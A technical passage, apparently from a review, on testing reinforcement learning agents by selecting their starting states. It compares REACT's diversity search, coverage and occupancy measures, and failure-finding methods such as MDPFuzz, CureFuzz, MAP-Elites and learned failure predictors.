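where d_max is the maximum change, l is the length of the window and L is that of the episode. If randomising 10 of 100 steps causes 40% of the maximum change, the score is log 0.4 − log 0.1 = 1.39. If it takes 20 steps to cause the same change, the score falls to 0.69, since the explanation was less precise.

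This formula also combines reward with length, but the researchers intervene in the episode to test whether the marked steps affected the outcome. REACT's fidelity involves no intervention or causal claim, and it can be high for a set of rollouts that explains nothing.

*ReShap* (2026), which replaces a policy with a simpler one that people can read, defines fidelity differently, as the percentage of states in which the two policies choose the same action. A readable copy that matched the FlatGrid11 agent in 76 of the 81 cells would have a fidelity of 94%, even if the other five were the cells in which the agent stands still. Fidelity scores from these three lines of work are not comparable.

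### Interquartile mean and optimality gap

The 2025 study also uses two summary statistics that became popular through rliable, a software library published in 2021 for comparing reinforcement learning algorithms. The *interquartile mean* discards the lowest and highest quarters of the values and averages the rest, so one lucky search hardly affects the comparison. If eight repeated searches have fidelities of 20, 22, 24, 25, 26, 27, 29 and 90, the ordinary mean is 32.9 and the interquartile mean is 25.5.

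The interquartile mean drops the highest and lowest quarters of the values, so it is a sensible way to average over repeated searches but a poor way to summarise the returns within a set. If seven of eight rollouts reach the target and one stands still, the interquartile mean discards the standstill, which is the behaviour the tester was looking for.

The *optimality gap* is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target score g:

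(1/k) Σ max(g − xᵢ, 0).

Scores above the target count as a gap of 0. Researchers usually rescale the scores so that the target is 1, but this example uses raw returns. With a target of 34 in FlatGrid11, ten standstills have a gap of 134, the largest possible. Five standstills and five successes have a gap of 67. Ten successes by ten different shortest routes have a gap of 0.

A large gap therefore shows that a set contains low returns, but the behaviour in it may not be varied. In this example, the set with the largest gap repeats one failure ten times. Testers can use the gap to see how badly an agent can do, but regret is a fairer measure of this because it compares each rollout with the best return possible from its own start. The gap uses a fixed target of 49, so even a perfect agent would have a positive gap from nearly every cell.

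### Coverage maps

A more direct way to describe a set of trajectories is to record where the agent went. Altmann and colleagues count how often the agent visits each cell of the grid and show the counts as a three-dimensional histogram. A simpler summary is *state coverage*, the share of all cells that at least one trajectory visits. Each of the two routes round the hole covers 7 cells, and together they cover 12, so adding the second route increases coverage.

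Coverage is especially informative when the grid is small and the agent is deterministic. If the target and layout are fixed, a deterministic agent's policy in FlatGrid11 is a list of 81 actions, one for each cell. Trajectories that together visit every cell reveal the whole list, including any cells where the agent stands still, while trajectories that cover only 70 cells leave 11 actions unknown.

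Altmann and colleagues assume that the few cells REACT left unvisited in HoleyGrid11 would lead to behaviour similar to what it had already found, because the search would otherwise have selected them. That is plausible if the search tried those cells. But the score favours trajectories that differ from the set as a whole, so the search could reject a short trajectory that passes close to others but ends in a hole. Running the agent from the remaining cells would show whether the assumption is correct, and would take little compute.

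In larger environments, coverage depends on how the tester divides the states into regions, or bins. Cutting each of FetchReach's six starting coordinates into ten slices gives a million bins. Feiden and Garcke avoid this grid by scattering a chosen number of points through the space and assigning every state to its nearest point. This keeps the number of bins manageable however many coordinates there are, but a single bin may contain quite different situations.

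### Occupancy measures

Coverage treats a cell that the agent crosses once like one in which it spends the whole episode. An *occupancy measure* keeps this information. For each pair of a state s and an action a, it gives the expected share of an episode's N steps on which the agent is in that state and takes that action:

x(s, a) = E[(1/N) Σ 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)].

The term 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds at step t and 0 otherwise. Feiden and Garcke estimate the measure for a robot by running the policy once, counting the state-action pairs in each bin, and dividing each count by the total.

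Occupancy distinguishes several of the cases that return and length do not. The two routes round the hole have no state-action pair in common, since even in their shared starting cell the agent moves up in one and down in the other. An agent that stands still spends the whole episode in the pairs for one cell. An agent that waits for 40 steps and then walks for 10 spends 80% of its time waiting and 2% on each step of the walk, whereas one that sets off at once spends 10% on each step.

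The definition also explains why return reveals so little. If the reward for each pair is r(s, a), the expected return is

N Σ x(s, a) r(s, a).

The return reduces a long list of shares to one number by multiplying each share by its reward and adding the results. When nearly every reward is −1, as in FlatGrid11, that number reflects how many steps the agent took, but not where it took them.

Occupancy omits some information too. It does not record order, so it does not distinguish an agent that circles one room and then another from an agent that circles them in reverse order. It also gives little weight to brief events, so a near collision that lasts one step in a thousand makes up only 0.1% of the occupancy, however important it is. The problem of starting distance also remains, because starting from different cells changes the occupancy even if the agent always takes a shortest route.

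Feiden and Garcke used occupancy to guide the training of many different policies, not to test one finished policy. In four tasks, occupancy was competitive with descriptions of behaviour hand-designed for each task. It beat the next best general-purpose description in one task and matched it in the other three. They judged each method by the best policy it found, so the results support using occupancy to guide a search but do not show how well it measures the diversity of a set of test rollouts.

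They chose this criterion because *coverage*, which in their field means the share of predefined kinds of behaviour with at least one example, is not comparable between methods that define the kinds differently. Tests of starting states have the same problem. If one tester defines 50 kinds and finds examples of 60% of them, and another defines 500 and finds examples of 40%, the percentages do not show who found more variety.

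### Input and output diversity

*Input diversity* is how much the starting states in a set of tests differ from one another, and *output diversity* is how much the resulting trajectories differ. Either can be high while the other is low. If the agent walks straight to the target from ten cells spread across FlatGrid11, the inputs are diverse but the behaviour is not. Two neighbouring cells in HoleyGrid11 are very similar inputs, but the agent might pass above a hole from one and fall into it from the other.

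Testers can measure the diversity of starting states and trajectories with *clustering*, in which an algorithm groups similar items. They cluster the two separately, then count the groups that each search method has reached. Suppose a method finds 20 failures whose starting states fall into eight groups and whose trajectories fall into one. The agent then fails in the same way in many different situations, possibly because of a single fault. If the starting states fall into one group and the trajectories into eight, the agent is very sensitive to small changes in the starting state within that group.

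To compare methods fairly, the tester has to pool the trajectories from all of them before clustering. Otherwise, each method gets its own set of groups, and the counts are not comparable. The methods also need the same search budget, since more rollouts usually reach more groups. The tester should fix the number of groups and the features that describe a trajectory before seeing which method does better.

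The choice of features determines whether starting distance affects the result. Clustering trajectories by position can put two shortest walks from opposite corners into different groups. The walks fall into the same group if the features are whether the agent arrived, its number of steps divided by the length of the shortest path, and the share of time it spent waiting. However, these features also group the two routes round the hole together. A tester who wants to separate the routes as well can add a feature for the side on which the agent passes the hole.

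The number of groups also doesn't show how evenly the rollouts are spread among them. Ten rollouts split nine to one and ten split five to five both form two groups. The entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the rollouts, is 0.33 for the first split and 0.69 for the second. A person who watches all ten rollouts may prefer the even split, since one odd rollout among nine ordinary ones is easy to dismiss, but one example is enough for a tester who only needs to find out that the behaviour exists.

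## Fixed, random and optimised starting states compared on the same agents

Altmann and colleagues ran the same trained agents from the fixed starting state used in training, from random starting states, and from starting states optimised by REACT. Their 2024 study compares trajectory returns and lengths, while the 2025 follow-up relies mainly on fidelity. Both use FlatGrid11, HoleyGrid11 and FetchReach.

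### FlatGrid11

Starting from the training cell gave a single return of 34. Altmann and colleagues found that random starting cells gave varied returns, but most were near the top of the range. REACT's starts covered more of the range, and more evenly. Some of them made the agent fail, and more of the agent's paths ran through distant parts of the grid.

In the 2025 study, fidelity was 0.355 for random starts and 0.744 for REACT. REACT's rollouts also passed through the outer cells more often than the random ones, though the researchers call this difference moderate and point out that the grid is simple and has no obstacles.

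Fidelity therefore doubled while the map of visited cells changed only a little. A few failures in which the agent moves back and forth between two cells could explain both results, because they strongly affect a length-weighted measure of returns but add only two cells to the map.

### HoleyGrid11

The agent for HoleyGrid11, the grid with holes, was trained with PPO for 150,000 steps on the same layout throughout. The researchers again chose an agent that had only just learned to succeed. Starting from the cell used in training, it reached the target in 14 steps with a return of 36.

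A tester could not tell from that result that the agent might fall into a hole, but rollouts from other cells included falls, with returns slightly below −50. A fall carries a 50-point penalty, so a return of −53, for example, means that the agent fell after about three steps. The failing starts must have been close to a hole, so a tester could look for more such failures by running the agent from every cell next to one.

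REACT's returns and lengths covered only a slightly wider range than those from random starts. The paths differed more clearly, as REACT's covered almost the whole grid while the random starts mostly led to direct routes to the target.

Returns varied less than in FlatGrid11, which Altmann and colleagues tentatively attribute to the holes. The scoring rules support this explanation, because an agent that stands still in FlatGrid11 loses 100 points, while one that soon falls into a hole loses little more than 50.

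REACT describes the agent as robust because the box in the plot of returns lies above zero, so about three quarters or more of the demonstrations succeeded. This is encouraging for a set of unusual trajectories, but it does not measure the agent's overall success rate, because the search selects for differences between trajectories and may discard any failure or success that resembles one it already has.

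These tests changed only the agent's starting position, so the REACT results do not show how the agent would behave if the holes moved. The *hyphi gym* collection has a pair of layouts, HoleyGrid and HoleyGridShift, for testing how well agents cope with changed conditions.

### Robot arms with short and long training

During training in FetchReach, the robot-arm task, the gripper always started at the centre and the target appeared at a random point in a surrounding cube of size 0.3. The tests also changed the gripper's starting position.

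The 2024 study compared agents trained for 100,000, 3 million and 5 million steps with SAC (soft actor-critic), a common algorithm for continuous control. Under training conditions, their returns were about −1.8, −1.7 and −1.6. An agent loses one point for each step it is away from the target, so all three spent fewer than two of the 50 steps away on average and differed by only a fifth of a step.

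The agents differed more in how far the gripper travelled, which was about 0.73 for the least-trained agent and 0.12 and 0.11 for the other two. Altmann and colleagues point out that someone with only these results might reject the least-trained agent, because it moved much more without getting a better return.

Random starts revealed no telling difference in return between the agents. With REACT's starts, agents that had trained longer had more varied returns and a lower median return. The agent trained for 100,000 steps reached its targets fastest, but its movements were the least precise. The other two were slower and moved less. The search also found an outlying trajectory for the agent trained for 3 million steps, which the researchers interpret as a weakness in its policy.

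They suggest that longer training overfitted the agents to the training task. However, REACT ran a separate search for each agent, so the three sets of returns came from different starting states. The search may have placed the gripper further from its target for some agents than for others. Running all three agents from all 90 selected starts would separate the two explanations and take 270 rollouts, far fewer than a single search.

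The random starts also moved the gripper away from the centre, and the three agents still had similar returns. If longer training did make the agents overfit and perform worse away from the centre, the effect is probably confined to a small part of the possible starts.

### Fidelity and the stage of training

The 2025 study used FetchReach agents trained for far fewer steps (50,000 to 150,000) and compared them by fidelity. The table also includes the two grids. Each value is an interquartile mean, and the last column is calculated by subtraction.

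| Agent | Random starts | REACT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlatGrid11 | 0.355 | 0.744 | +0.389 |
| HoleyGrid11 | 1.486 | 2.130 | +0.644 |
| FetchReach, 50,000 steps | 0.106 | 0.842 | +0.736 |
| FetchReach, 100,000 steps | 1.681 | 1.373 | −0.308 |
| FetchReach, 150,000 steps | 0.173 | 0.137 | −0.036 |

Percentage increases give a different impression of these results than absolute gains do. Fidelity rose by 110% in FlatGrid11 and by only 43% in HoleyGrid11, although the absolute gain was larger in HoleyGrid11. For the least-trained FetchReach agent, the increase was almost 700%, mainly because the value for random starts was close to zero. The "up to 400%" in the conference abstract by Altmann and colleagues also needs caution, because the abstract does not give the baseline value.

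REACT had a clear advantage over random starts for the FetchReach agent trained for 50,000 steps, but none for the agents trained for 100,000 and 150,000 steps. At 50,000 steps, random starts showed little variation in returns, and REACT found much more. At 100,000 steps, random starts produced a fidelity of 1.681, so a tester did not need a search to see varied results. At 150,000 steps, neither method found much variation.

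The peak in the middle could occur because the agent goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding during training. If each rollout can have only two possible returns and a share q of rollouts gets the higher one, the standard deviation is proportional to √(q(1 − q)). This is largest, at 0.5, when half the rollouts succeed, and only 0.22 when 5% or 95% do. However, the 2024 agent with 100,000 steps of training already reached its target quickly, which does not fit an agent that fails half the time.

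For the more mature agents, REACT's paths still covered more space than those from random starts. The search may therefore help a tester who wants to know where the arm goes, even when the returns show no benefit. Some of the extra coverage may come from starting positions that are further apart rather than from different behaviour.

The results from the two studies are hard to reconcile. The longest-trained agent in the 2025 study had 150,000 steps, only 50,000 more than the least-trained agent in the 2024 study. Yet in the 2024 study, REACT's starts revealed the most about the agents with 3 and 5 million steps. The search may be useful very early in training, add little once the agent becomes competent, and become useful again after very long training. The contrast could also be due to the studies' different measures. Testing agents trained for 50,000 to 5 million steps with a single measure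 would help to settle this.

### Optimising fidelity directly

As another baseline, the 2025 study used fidelity as the genetic algorithm's objective. Fidelity fell from about 0.35 to 0.25 over 40 generations in FlatGrid11, and from about 1.5 to below 0.3 in HoleyGrid11. The researchers conclude that searching for diversity is a better way to reach high fidelity than searching for fidelity directly.

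This conclusion is too strong for the grids. A search that kept the best set of ten trajectories it had found could not end with lower fidelity than it started with. The baseline failed to optimise its objective, so its poor result is weak evidence against that objective.

A possible cause is that fidelity describes a whole set of trajectories, while the genetic algorithm keeps or discards each one individually. Suppose nine of ten rollouts reach the target and one fails. The failure deviates most from the average, so it gets a high score. If the search collects more failures without updating the older scores, it could end up with ten similar failures and almost no variation. A stronger baseline would accept a new trajectory only if it increased the fidelity of the whole set. The problem may depend on the task, since searching directly for fidelity worked better than REACT for the mature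 FetchReach agents.

The searches that used only parts of REACT's score provide better evidence. The full score generally did better than its parts. It had the highest fidelity in HoleyGrid11, slightly above global diversity alone, but global diversity alone did slightly better in FlatGrid11. Searches guided only by local diversity had a fidelity near zero in both grids. Most of the benefit in the grids therefore seems to come from choosing paths that are far apart.

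Local diversity alone probably did badly because it rewards every trajectory for visiting many cells, even if the others in the set do too. Ten long, winding paths can all score well and have similar returns. The full score avoids this by comparing each trajectory with its nearest neighbour in the set. In HoleyGrid11, a plain sum of the three ingredients also did worse than the full score. The sum does not compare a trajectory's local diversity and certainty with those of other trajectories.

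### Ten rollouts against 530

The random baseline is the search's first generation, so a lucky or unlucky draw affects both methods. But the search then uses many more rollouts.

With 13 new starts per generation, the search runs about 530 rollouts in a grid, or about 53 times the random baseline's ten. That total comes from the 2024 study's formulas, and the actual number depends on the program. Crossover can produce two children from each pair of parents, and if the program kept both, the total would be 850. For the 2024 robot-arm search, the totals are about 38,000 rollouts for the search and 30 for the random baseline.

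Comparing ten demonstrations from each method is still reasonable from the viewer's perspective. If computing time is plentiful, the extra rollouts hardly matter to the viewer. But a random method could also use that time to run many starts and show only the ten most varied.

In FlatGrid11, even random sampling would leave little to discover after 530 rollouts. Uniform draws would miss any particular one of the 81 cells with probability (80/81)⁵³⁰, or about 0.14%, and would include every cell about 90% of the time. REACT's own search also uses 530 rollouts, so at least 449 of them must start from a cell it has already tried.

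However, the larger budget alone does not explain REACT's results, because the searches for local diversity ran for just as long and ended with less varied returns than ten random starts. A larger budget helps only if the score selects suitable trajectories. It is still unclear whether crossover and mutation find better candidates by that score than new random draws would.

In the HoleyGrid11 search, REACT's fidelity fell slightly during the first ten generations, then rose above 2 by the end. By the same calculation, the search had used about 140 rollouts before fidelity began to improve. A tester limited to 140 rollouts would have achieved slightly higher fidelity by keeping the original ten random starts.

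### A fairer test

The most direct test would run REACT's program with crossover and mutation switched off. Each generation would receive 13 new random starts instead of 13 altered ones. Both methods would then use 530 rollouts, the same score and the same selection rule, so any difference in the results would come from how they generate new starts.

A second version could correct for out-of-date scores by storing all 530 trajectories from each method and choosing the ten afterwards. Selection could start from the same reference trajectory for both methods, such as the one from the training cell, then repeatedly add the trajectory with the highest joint score relative to those already chosen. This needs no further rollouts and removes the advantage of trajectories that entered the set early.

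Ten starts spaced evenly through the environment, chosen without running the agent, would also be a useful comparison. If they did almost as well as REACT, much of REACT's advantage would come simply from starting in different places.

Some invented fidelity values for FlatGrid11 show how a tester could read the results.

| Method | Rollouts | Invented fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random starts | 10 | 0.36 |
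| Ten evenly spaced starts | 10 | 0.45 |
| The best ten of 530 random starts | 530 | 0.70 |
| REACT | 530 | 0.74 |

In this case, REACT improves on ten random starts by 0.38. Selecting from more rollouts accounts for 0.34 of that, and crossover and mutation account for the other 0.04. The published comparison gives only the first and last of these four figures, so it cannot separate the two effects.

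The comparison would be more informative for the robot arm, where nobody can try every start. A tester running 38,000 random rollouts would have only about a 2% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in one rollout in 10,000. To justify the search, REACT would need to find rarer behaviour or find the same behaviour in fewer rollouts. Reporting the results after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rollouts would show whether it does.

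The test also needs more agents. In the 2024 grid results, Altmann and colleagues repeated the search with ten random seeds but used one trained agent per setting. The repetitions show how much the search's results vary with the seed, but not whether another agent trained the same way would give the same results.

Suppose a tester trains m agents and runs k searches on each. If σ_a² is the variance between agents and σ_s² is the variance between searches on the same agent, the variance of the overall average is

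σ_a² / m + σ_s² / (mk).

With one agent and ten searches, the variance is σ_a² + σ_s²/10, and more searches reduce only the second term. With ten agents and one search each, it is σ_a²/10 + σ_s²/10. If σ_a² and σ_s² are equal, the second design reduces the variance from 1.1σ_a² to 0.2σ_a². It needs more training but the same number of searches.

Testing several agents would also allow a simple check of REACT's advantage over random search. With ten agents, if the two methods were equally likely to do better on each, the chance that one of them would win on all ten is about 0.2%, and the chance that one would win on at least eight is 11%. An eight-to-two result would therefore be weak evidence.

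Training several agents for each duration is especially important for the claims about training stage. The three FetchReach results for 50,000, 100,000 and 150,000 steps could reflect either the amount of training or peculiarities of the three policies.

Altmann and colleagues did not study what people learn from the demonstrations. A final comparison could test this by having participants watch ten rollouts from one of the methods, then predict whether the agent would succeed from starts they had not seen. These starts should include both ordinary and difficult ones, because participants who had seen mostly failures could otherwise score well by always predicting failure.

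## Searching for starting states that make an agent fail

REACT searches for starting states whose rollouts differ from those it already has, so it finds a failure only if that failure is also different. Other methods search for failures directly. Whether a rollout failed is a yes-or-no result, so until the first failure it doesn't show which starting states came closest to causing one. These methods therefore guide the search with another signal, such as a falling return, an unfamiliar trajectory or a learned prediction of failure.

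### One cycle of MDPFuzz

Fuzzing tests software with large numbers of inputs, many of them made by altering earlier ones. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) applies it to agents by altering their starting states. The tester supplies a policy, a simulator and limits on valid starting states, and gets back a list of starting states from which the agent crashed. The method uses the states and rewards from each rollout but needs no access to the agent's network.

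The search first fills a pool with random starts. For each start s, it makes a small random change Δ, runs the policy from both versions and calculates the *sensitivity*

E(s) = |G(s) − G(s + Δ)| / ‖Δ‖,

where G is the return and ‖Δ‖ is the size of the change. If a tiny change in the start costs the agent a lot of return, a slightly different change may make it fail. The search then repeats this cycle, for 12 hours in the experiments:

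1. Pick a start from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity.
2. Alter it at random and check that the result is valid.
3. Run the policy from the altered start.
4. If the agent crashes, add the altered start to the output.
5. Otherwise, put it in the pool if its return is lower than that of the start it came from, or if its trajectory is unusual. Measure the sensitivity of any start that enters the pool.

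Suppose the pool for BipedalWalker, the two-legged robot on rough ground, contains three starts with sensitivities of 2, 6 and 12. The search picks them with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. It picks the third, which had a return of 280, and changes one obstacle on the robot's path from steps to a pit. The table shows four invented outcomes. Unusual trajectories have a low density, and the threshold is 0.01.

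| What the robot does | Return | Density | What the search does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls into the pit | 90 | 0.004 | Reports a crash |
| Stumbles and carries on | 240 | 0.030 | Keeps the start because the return fell |
| Crosses in an unfamiliar way | 285 | 0.008 | Keeps the start because the density is low |
| Walks as usual | 282 | 0.030 | Discards the start |

The density comes from a statistical model of the trajectories so far. Fitting such a model to whole trajectories would be hard, since 100 states with 17 numbers each make 1,700 numbers. Pang and colleagues avoid this by using the *Markov property*, which means that the next state depends only on the current one. The density of a trajectory then splits into factors:

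p(s₀, s₁, …) = p(s₀) × [p(s₀, s₁) / p(s₀)] × [p(s₁, s₂) / p(s₁)] × …

The search therefore needs only two fitted densities, one for single states and one for pairs of successive states. Each is a *Gaussian mixture*, a sum of bell-shaped curves. When the search finds an unusual trajectory, it updates both mixtures. In an example from the paper, a new trajectory has a density of 0.008, and the update raises it to 0.048. Similar trajectories then no longer count as unusual. Checking one trajectory this way took 0.25 seconds, however many came before it, while measuring its distance to each of 3,000 earlier trajectories took 157 seconds.

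A search that keeps starting states with low return can keep some from which the agent behaves perfectly, because starting further from the target can also lower the return.

Pang and colleagues tested their search on five systems, not all of them trained by reinforcement learning. For a driving agent in CARLA, two hours of random sampling produced one crash, and the 12-hour search that followed found an average of 162. The evidence that the search helps is weaker for BipedalWalker, where it found 124 crashes among 6,602 altered starts (1.9%). Kang and colleagues measured a 1.6% failure rate from random starts for an agent trained with the same algorithm.

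In the original MDPFuzz experiments, the search found fewer crashes without the density model, but *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) found that this simpler version did better in most cases.

### Novelty as a prediction error

CureFuzz, by He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, has the same inputs and outputs as MDPFuzz but measures novelty with two small neural networks. The first, the *target*, has random weights that never change. It turns each state into some arbitrary numbers. The second, the *predictor*, learns to produce the same numbers. The novelty of a state is the squared difference between their outputs,

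‖T(s) − P(s)‖²,

and the novelty of a trajectory is the average over its states.

The target's outputs are arbitrary, but the predictor can match them only for states like those it has trained on, so the squared difference between their outputs measures a state's novelty. For example, if the target gives 0.8 for a state the search has never met and the predictor gives 0.3, the novelty is 0.5², or 0.25. If the predictor gives 0.7 after training on many similar states, the novelty drops to 0.01. In CARLA, measuring novelty this way cut the analysis time from 0.855 to 0.008 seconds, which leaves more of the 12 hours for rollouts.

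CureFuzz also chooses differently which start to alter. Each start gets a score

E = e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γd,

where r is the return, i is the novelty, and d is the distance between the final states of two rollouts, one from the start itself and one from a slightly altered copy. The constants α, β and γ set the scale of each term. A start scores well if the agent did badly from it, if its trajectory was unfamiliar, or if a small change led the agent to a very different end. The first two terms are exponential, so one of them can easily swamp the others. With α = 0.1, a return of −100 contributes about 22,000 and a return of zero contributes 1.

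He and colleagues ran CureFuzz and MDPFuzz for 12 hours on the same five systems. CureFuzz found more crashes on all of them, including 295 to 120 for the reinforcement learning agent in CARLA and 658 to 126 in BipedalWalker. These comparisons with MDPFuzz don't show whether CureFuzz is better than random starts.

### Stopping early and generating new starts

Most rollouts in a fuzzing campaign show nothing new, and a slow simulator spends as long on them as on the interesting ones. SeqDivFuzz, as Kang and colleagues describe it, saves some of this time by checking during the rollout whether the trajectory is becoming different from earlier ones, and ending the rollout early if it is not.

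Stopping familiar-looking rollouts early can greatly reduce the number of steps simulated. If the search stops half of its rollouts after a fifth of their steps, the average rollout takes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 of the full length, so the search can run 67% more rollouts in the same number of steps. However, it may miss failures that begin with a long stretch of ordinary behaviour. If a walking robot always falls at step 250 after a normal start, a search that stops familiar-looking rollouts at step 60 will miss the fall.

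Another method generates new starts instead of altering earlier ones. It uses a *diffusion model*, a neural network that learns to remove noise from examples and can then turn pure noise into new examples, as image generators do. According to Kang and colleagues, the method trains the model on normal starting states and then generates varied starts that deviate from them. A generated start can combine features that a fuzzer would need many small steps to bring together. However, the search deliberately leaves the range of normal starts, so users need to check that the situation behind each failure is solvable and plausible.

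### An archive with one cell for each kind of behaviour

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a tester gains little from many inputs that cause similar crashes. They use *quality diversity*, a family of search methods that keep the best result found for each kind of behaviour. The tester supplies a policy, a simulator and two measurements of the agent's behaviour in a rollout. These measurements form the axes of a grid, called an archive, in which each cell holds one starting state. The search returns the whole archive.

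Quality diversity is usually used to search for policies with high returns, but here the policy is fixed and each candidate is a starting state, with lower returns ranked as better.

In Lunar Lander, for example, the agent has to land a spacecraft on a pad, and the starting state sets the initial push on the craft. Mazouni and colleagues described each rollout by the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. Their grid had 50 by 50 cells. To show how an archive fills up, this invented run uses only six, where the position is left, centre or right and the speed is slow or fast.

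| Rollout | First contact | Return | Crash? | Change to the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | centre, slow | 250 | no | Fills an empty cell |
| 2 | left, slow | 180 | no | Fills an empty cell |
| 3 | centre, slow | 210 | no | Replaces rollout 1, which had a higher return |
| 4 | right, fast | −90 | yes | Fills an empty cell |
| 5 | right, fast | −60 | yes | None, because rollout 4 had a lower return |
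| 6 | left, fast | −100 | yes | Fills an empty cell |

After six rollouts, the archive looks like this:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | 180 | 210 | empty |
| **Fast** | −100, crash | empty | −90, crash |

The search would next pick starts from the archive, alter them slightly and run the policy again. It has found three crashes but stores only two, because two were of the same kind. The empty cells represent behaviour the search has not yet found, though the agent may be unable to produce it from any start.

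MAP-Elites is the standard algorithm of this type. The researchers compared it with Novelty Search, which ignores return and looks only for new behaviour, and with MDPFuzz. They ran each method with ten random seeds, using 5,000 rollouts per run. The table shows how many more or fewer failing starts each method found than random testing.

| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
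| BipedalWalker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Lunar Lander | up to +206% | up to +152% | about the same |
| Taxi | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

In Taxi, the agent picks up a passenger in a grid and drops them off. Only MAP-Elites, which used random starts for its first 1,000 rollouts, beat random testing in all three tasks.

The evidence that MAP-Elites finds more varied failures than random testing comes mostly from Lunar Lander, where it filled 189% more cells with failures. In the other two tasks, the methods hardly differed on this measure. Even in Lunar Lander, the result depends on how variety is measured, since the agent's final positions in failed rollouts were up to 30% closer together than with random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft first touched down in many different places, then slid into the same edge of the landscape. These landings would fill different cells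 in the archive, even though an engineer might consider them the same failure.

Changing the axes also changed how many failures the search found. In BipedalWalker, Novelty Search found 90% more failures than random testing with one pair of measurements as axes and about 20% fewer with another. MAP-Elites was more consistent, finding at least 11.5% more failures than random testing with each of the four pairs.

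### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A program that could predict failure from the starting state alone would let the tester skip most rollouts. Training such a program requires examples of failure, but a good agent rarely fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, took examples from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often.

The predictor is a neural network trained on data from the agent's training episodes: the starting state, how far training had progressed, any extra randomness in the agent's actions, and whether the episode failed. To test the finished agent, the method draws a batch of random starting states and uses the predictor to estimate the probability of failure from each. It runs the agent only from the state with the highest estimate, then draws a new batch.

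The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. The researchers give a simple case in which the probability of failure is a product,

f(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ),

where g measures how difficult the start x is and h measures how prone the agent θ is to fail. If a weak agent fails 1,000 times as often as the finished one, its episodes supply examples for learning g 1,000 times as fast. The predictor may badly misjudge h for the finished agent, but this doesn't matter for the search, because h is the same for every start and leaves their order unchanged. If the finished agent has a fault that no earlier version had, however, the predictor has no examples of it.

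Uesato and colleagues tested five agents in each of two tasks: driving a simulated car without hitting a wall and keeping a humanoid robot on its feet. The table gives the median of the expected number of rollouts needed to find one failure.

| Task | Random starts | Predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

The humanoid agents trained for about 300,000 episodes. By the formula for the chance of a miss, a tester would need about 330,000 random rollouts, more than the agents had in training, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

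The gain in time is smaller because the predictor also has to be trained. In driving, random testing took an average of 2.7 hours to find a failure, while the predictor took about 6 minutes including its training, a 27-fold gain. For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours and the predictor took 76 minutes, a 61-fold gain. The predictor needs training only once, so the training time matters less if the tester wants many failures.

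The researchers also tried rerunning the starts that had caused failures in training, most recent first. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 rollouts to find a failure, far fewer than random starts needed, and required almost no extra work. But it can find none if an agent has learned to handle those starts while still failing from others, as happened with one of the five humanoid agents.

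### Estimating a failure rate with a guided search

Unlike most failure searches, Uesato and colleagues' method can also estimate how often the agent fails, because it draws candidates from a known start distribution. To do so, it tests a random start x with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted probability of failure. It then weights each failure in proportion to 1/√f(x) to correct for testing difficult starts more often than they occur in that distribution.

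Suppose 99% of starts are easy, with a failure probability of 0.01%, and 1% are hard, with a failure probability of 25%. The true failure rate is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.26%.

The method accepts easy starts with probability 0.01 and hard ones with probability 0.5. Hard starts therefore make up about 34% of the tests instead of 1%, and 8.4% of the rollouts fail instead of 0.26%. Each failure from a hard start counts as 0.03 of a failure and each one from an easy start as about 1.5, so the weighted average failure rate is still 0.26%. Using the square root of the predicted failure probability gives the most precise estimate when the predictions are correct. If they are wrong but never zero, the estimate is still correct on average but less precise.

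On the humanoid task, estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three of its true value with 95% probability took 15,000 rollouts with the predictor and 510,000 without it. On the driving task, it took 750 with the predictor and 11,000 without. If the predictor wrongly rates a starting state as safe, the method would seldom test that state, so with a limited number of rollouts the estimate will often be too low.

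Searching for failures matters when a developer has to choose between good agents. The researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. With random starts, 36 never failed during the evaluation, so there was no basis for choosing between them. The version selected using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one selected by random testing.

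### A substitute for the simulator

Uesato and colleagues' predictor chooses among random starts, so it can only find a very difficult start if the batch contains one. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, present INDAGO, a tool that uses a predictor to build difficult starts. Like the earlier predictor, INDAGO's learns from the agent's training episodes. It acts as a *surrogate* for the simulator by estimating, without running the agent, whether a start will lead to failure.

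One of the tasks used to test INDAGO is parking a car. A starting state consists of 24 numbers, which give the target space, the car's position and heading, and which of the 20 spaces are occupied. INDAGO can begin its search from a starting state that made the agent fail during training. The finished agent may have learned to handle that state, but could still fail if the state is changed. In one of the paper's examples, the search turns the car round, so the agent has to reverse its direction before it can park.

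INDAGO calculates the gradient of the surrogate's prediction, which shows how much a slight change to each number would raise or lower the predicted probability of failure. It then changes the number with the largest effect, in the direction that makes failure more likely. The search repeats this many times, either improving a single start or evolving a population of them. The agent runs only after the search ends, from the start with the highest prediction, to check whether it really fails.

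The surrogate can be wrong. A failure during training may have been caused by a random exploratory action rather than by the starting state. The search can also select states whose failure risk the surrogate overestimates, because it maximises the prediction regardless of reliability. The final rollout identifies these false alarms, but each one uses up a rollout.

Biagiola and Tonella report that their method, INDAGO, found 50% more failures than Uesato and colleagues' sampling method across parking, a walking humanoid and a self-driving car. The failing starts it found were 78% more diverse, and the agent's behaviour from them was 74% more diverse. Uesato and colleagues' method is also guided, so these percentages don't measure INDAGO's gains over random starts.

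Both methods need records from training, which people testing someone else's agent may not have. MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and the archive methods work without these records.

### Making the search look for different failures

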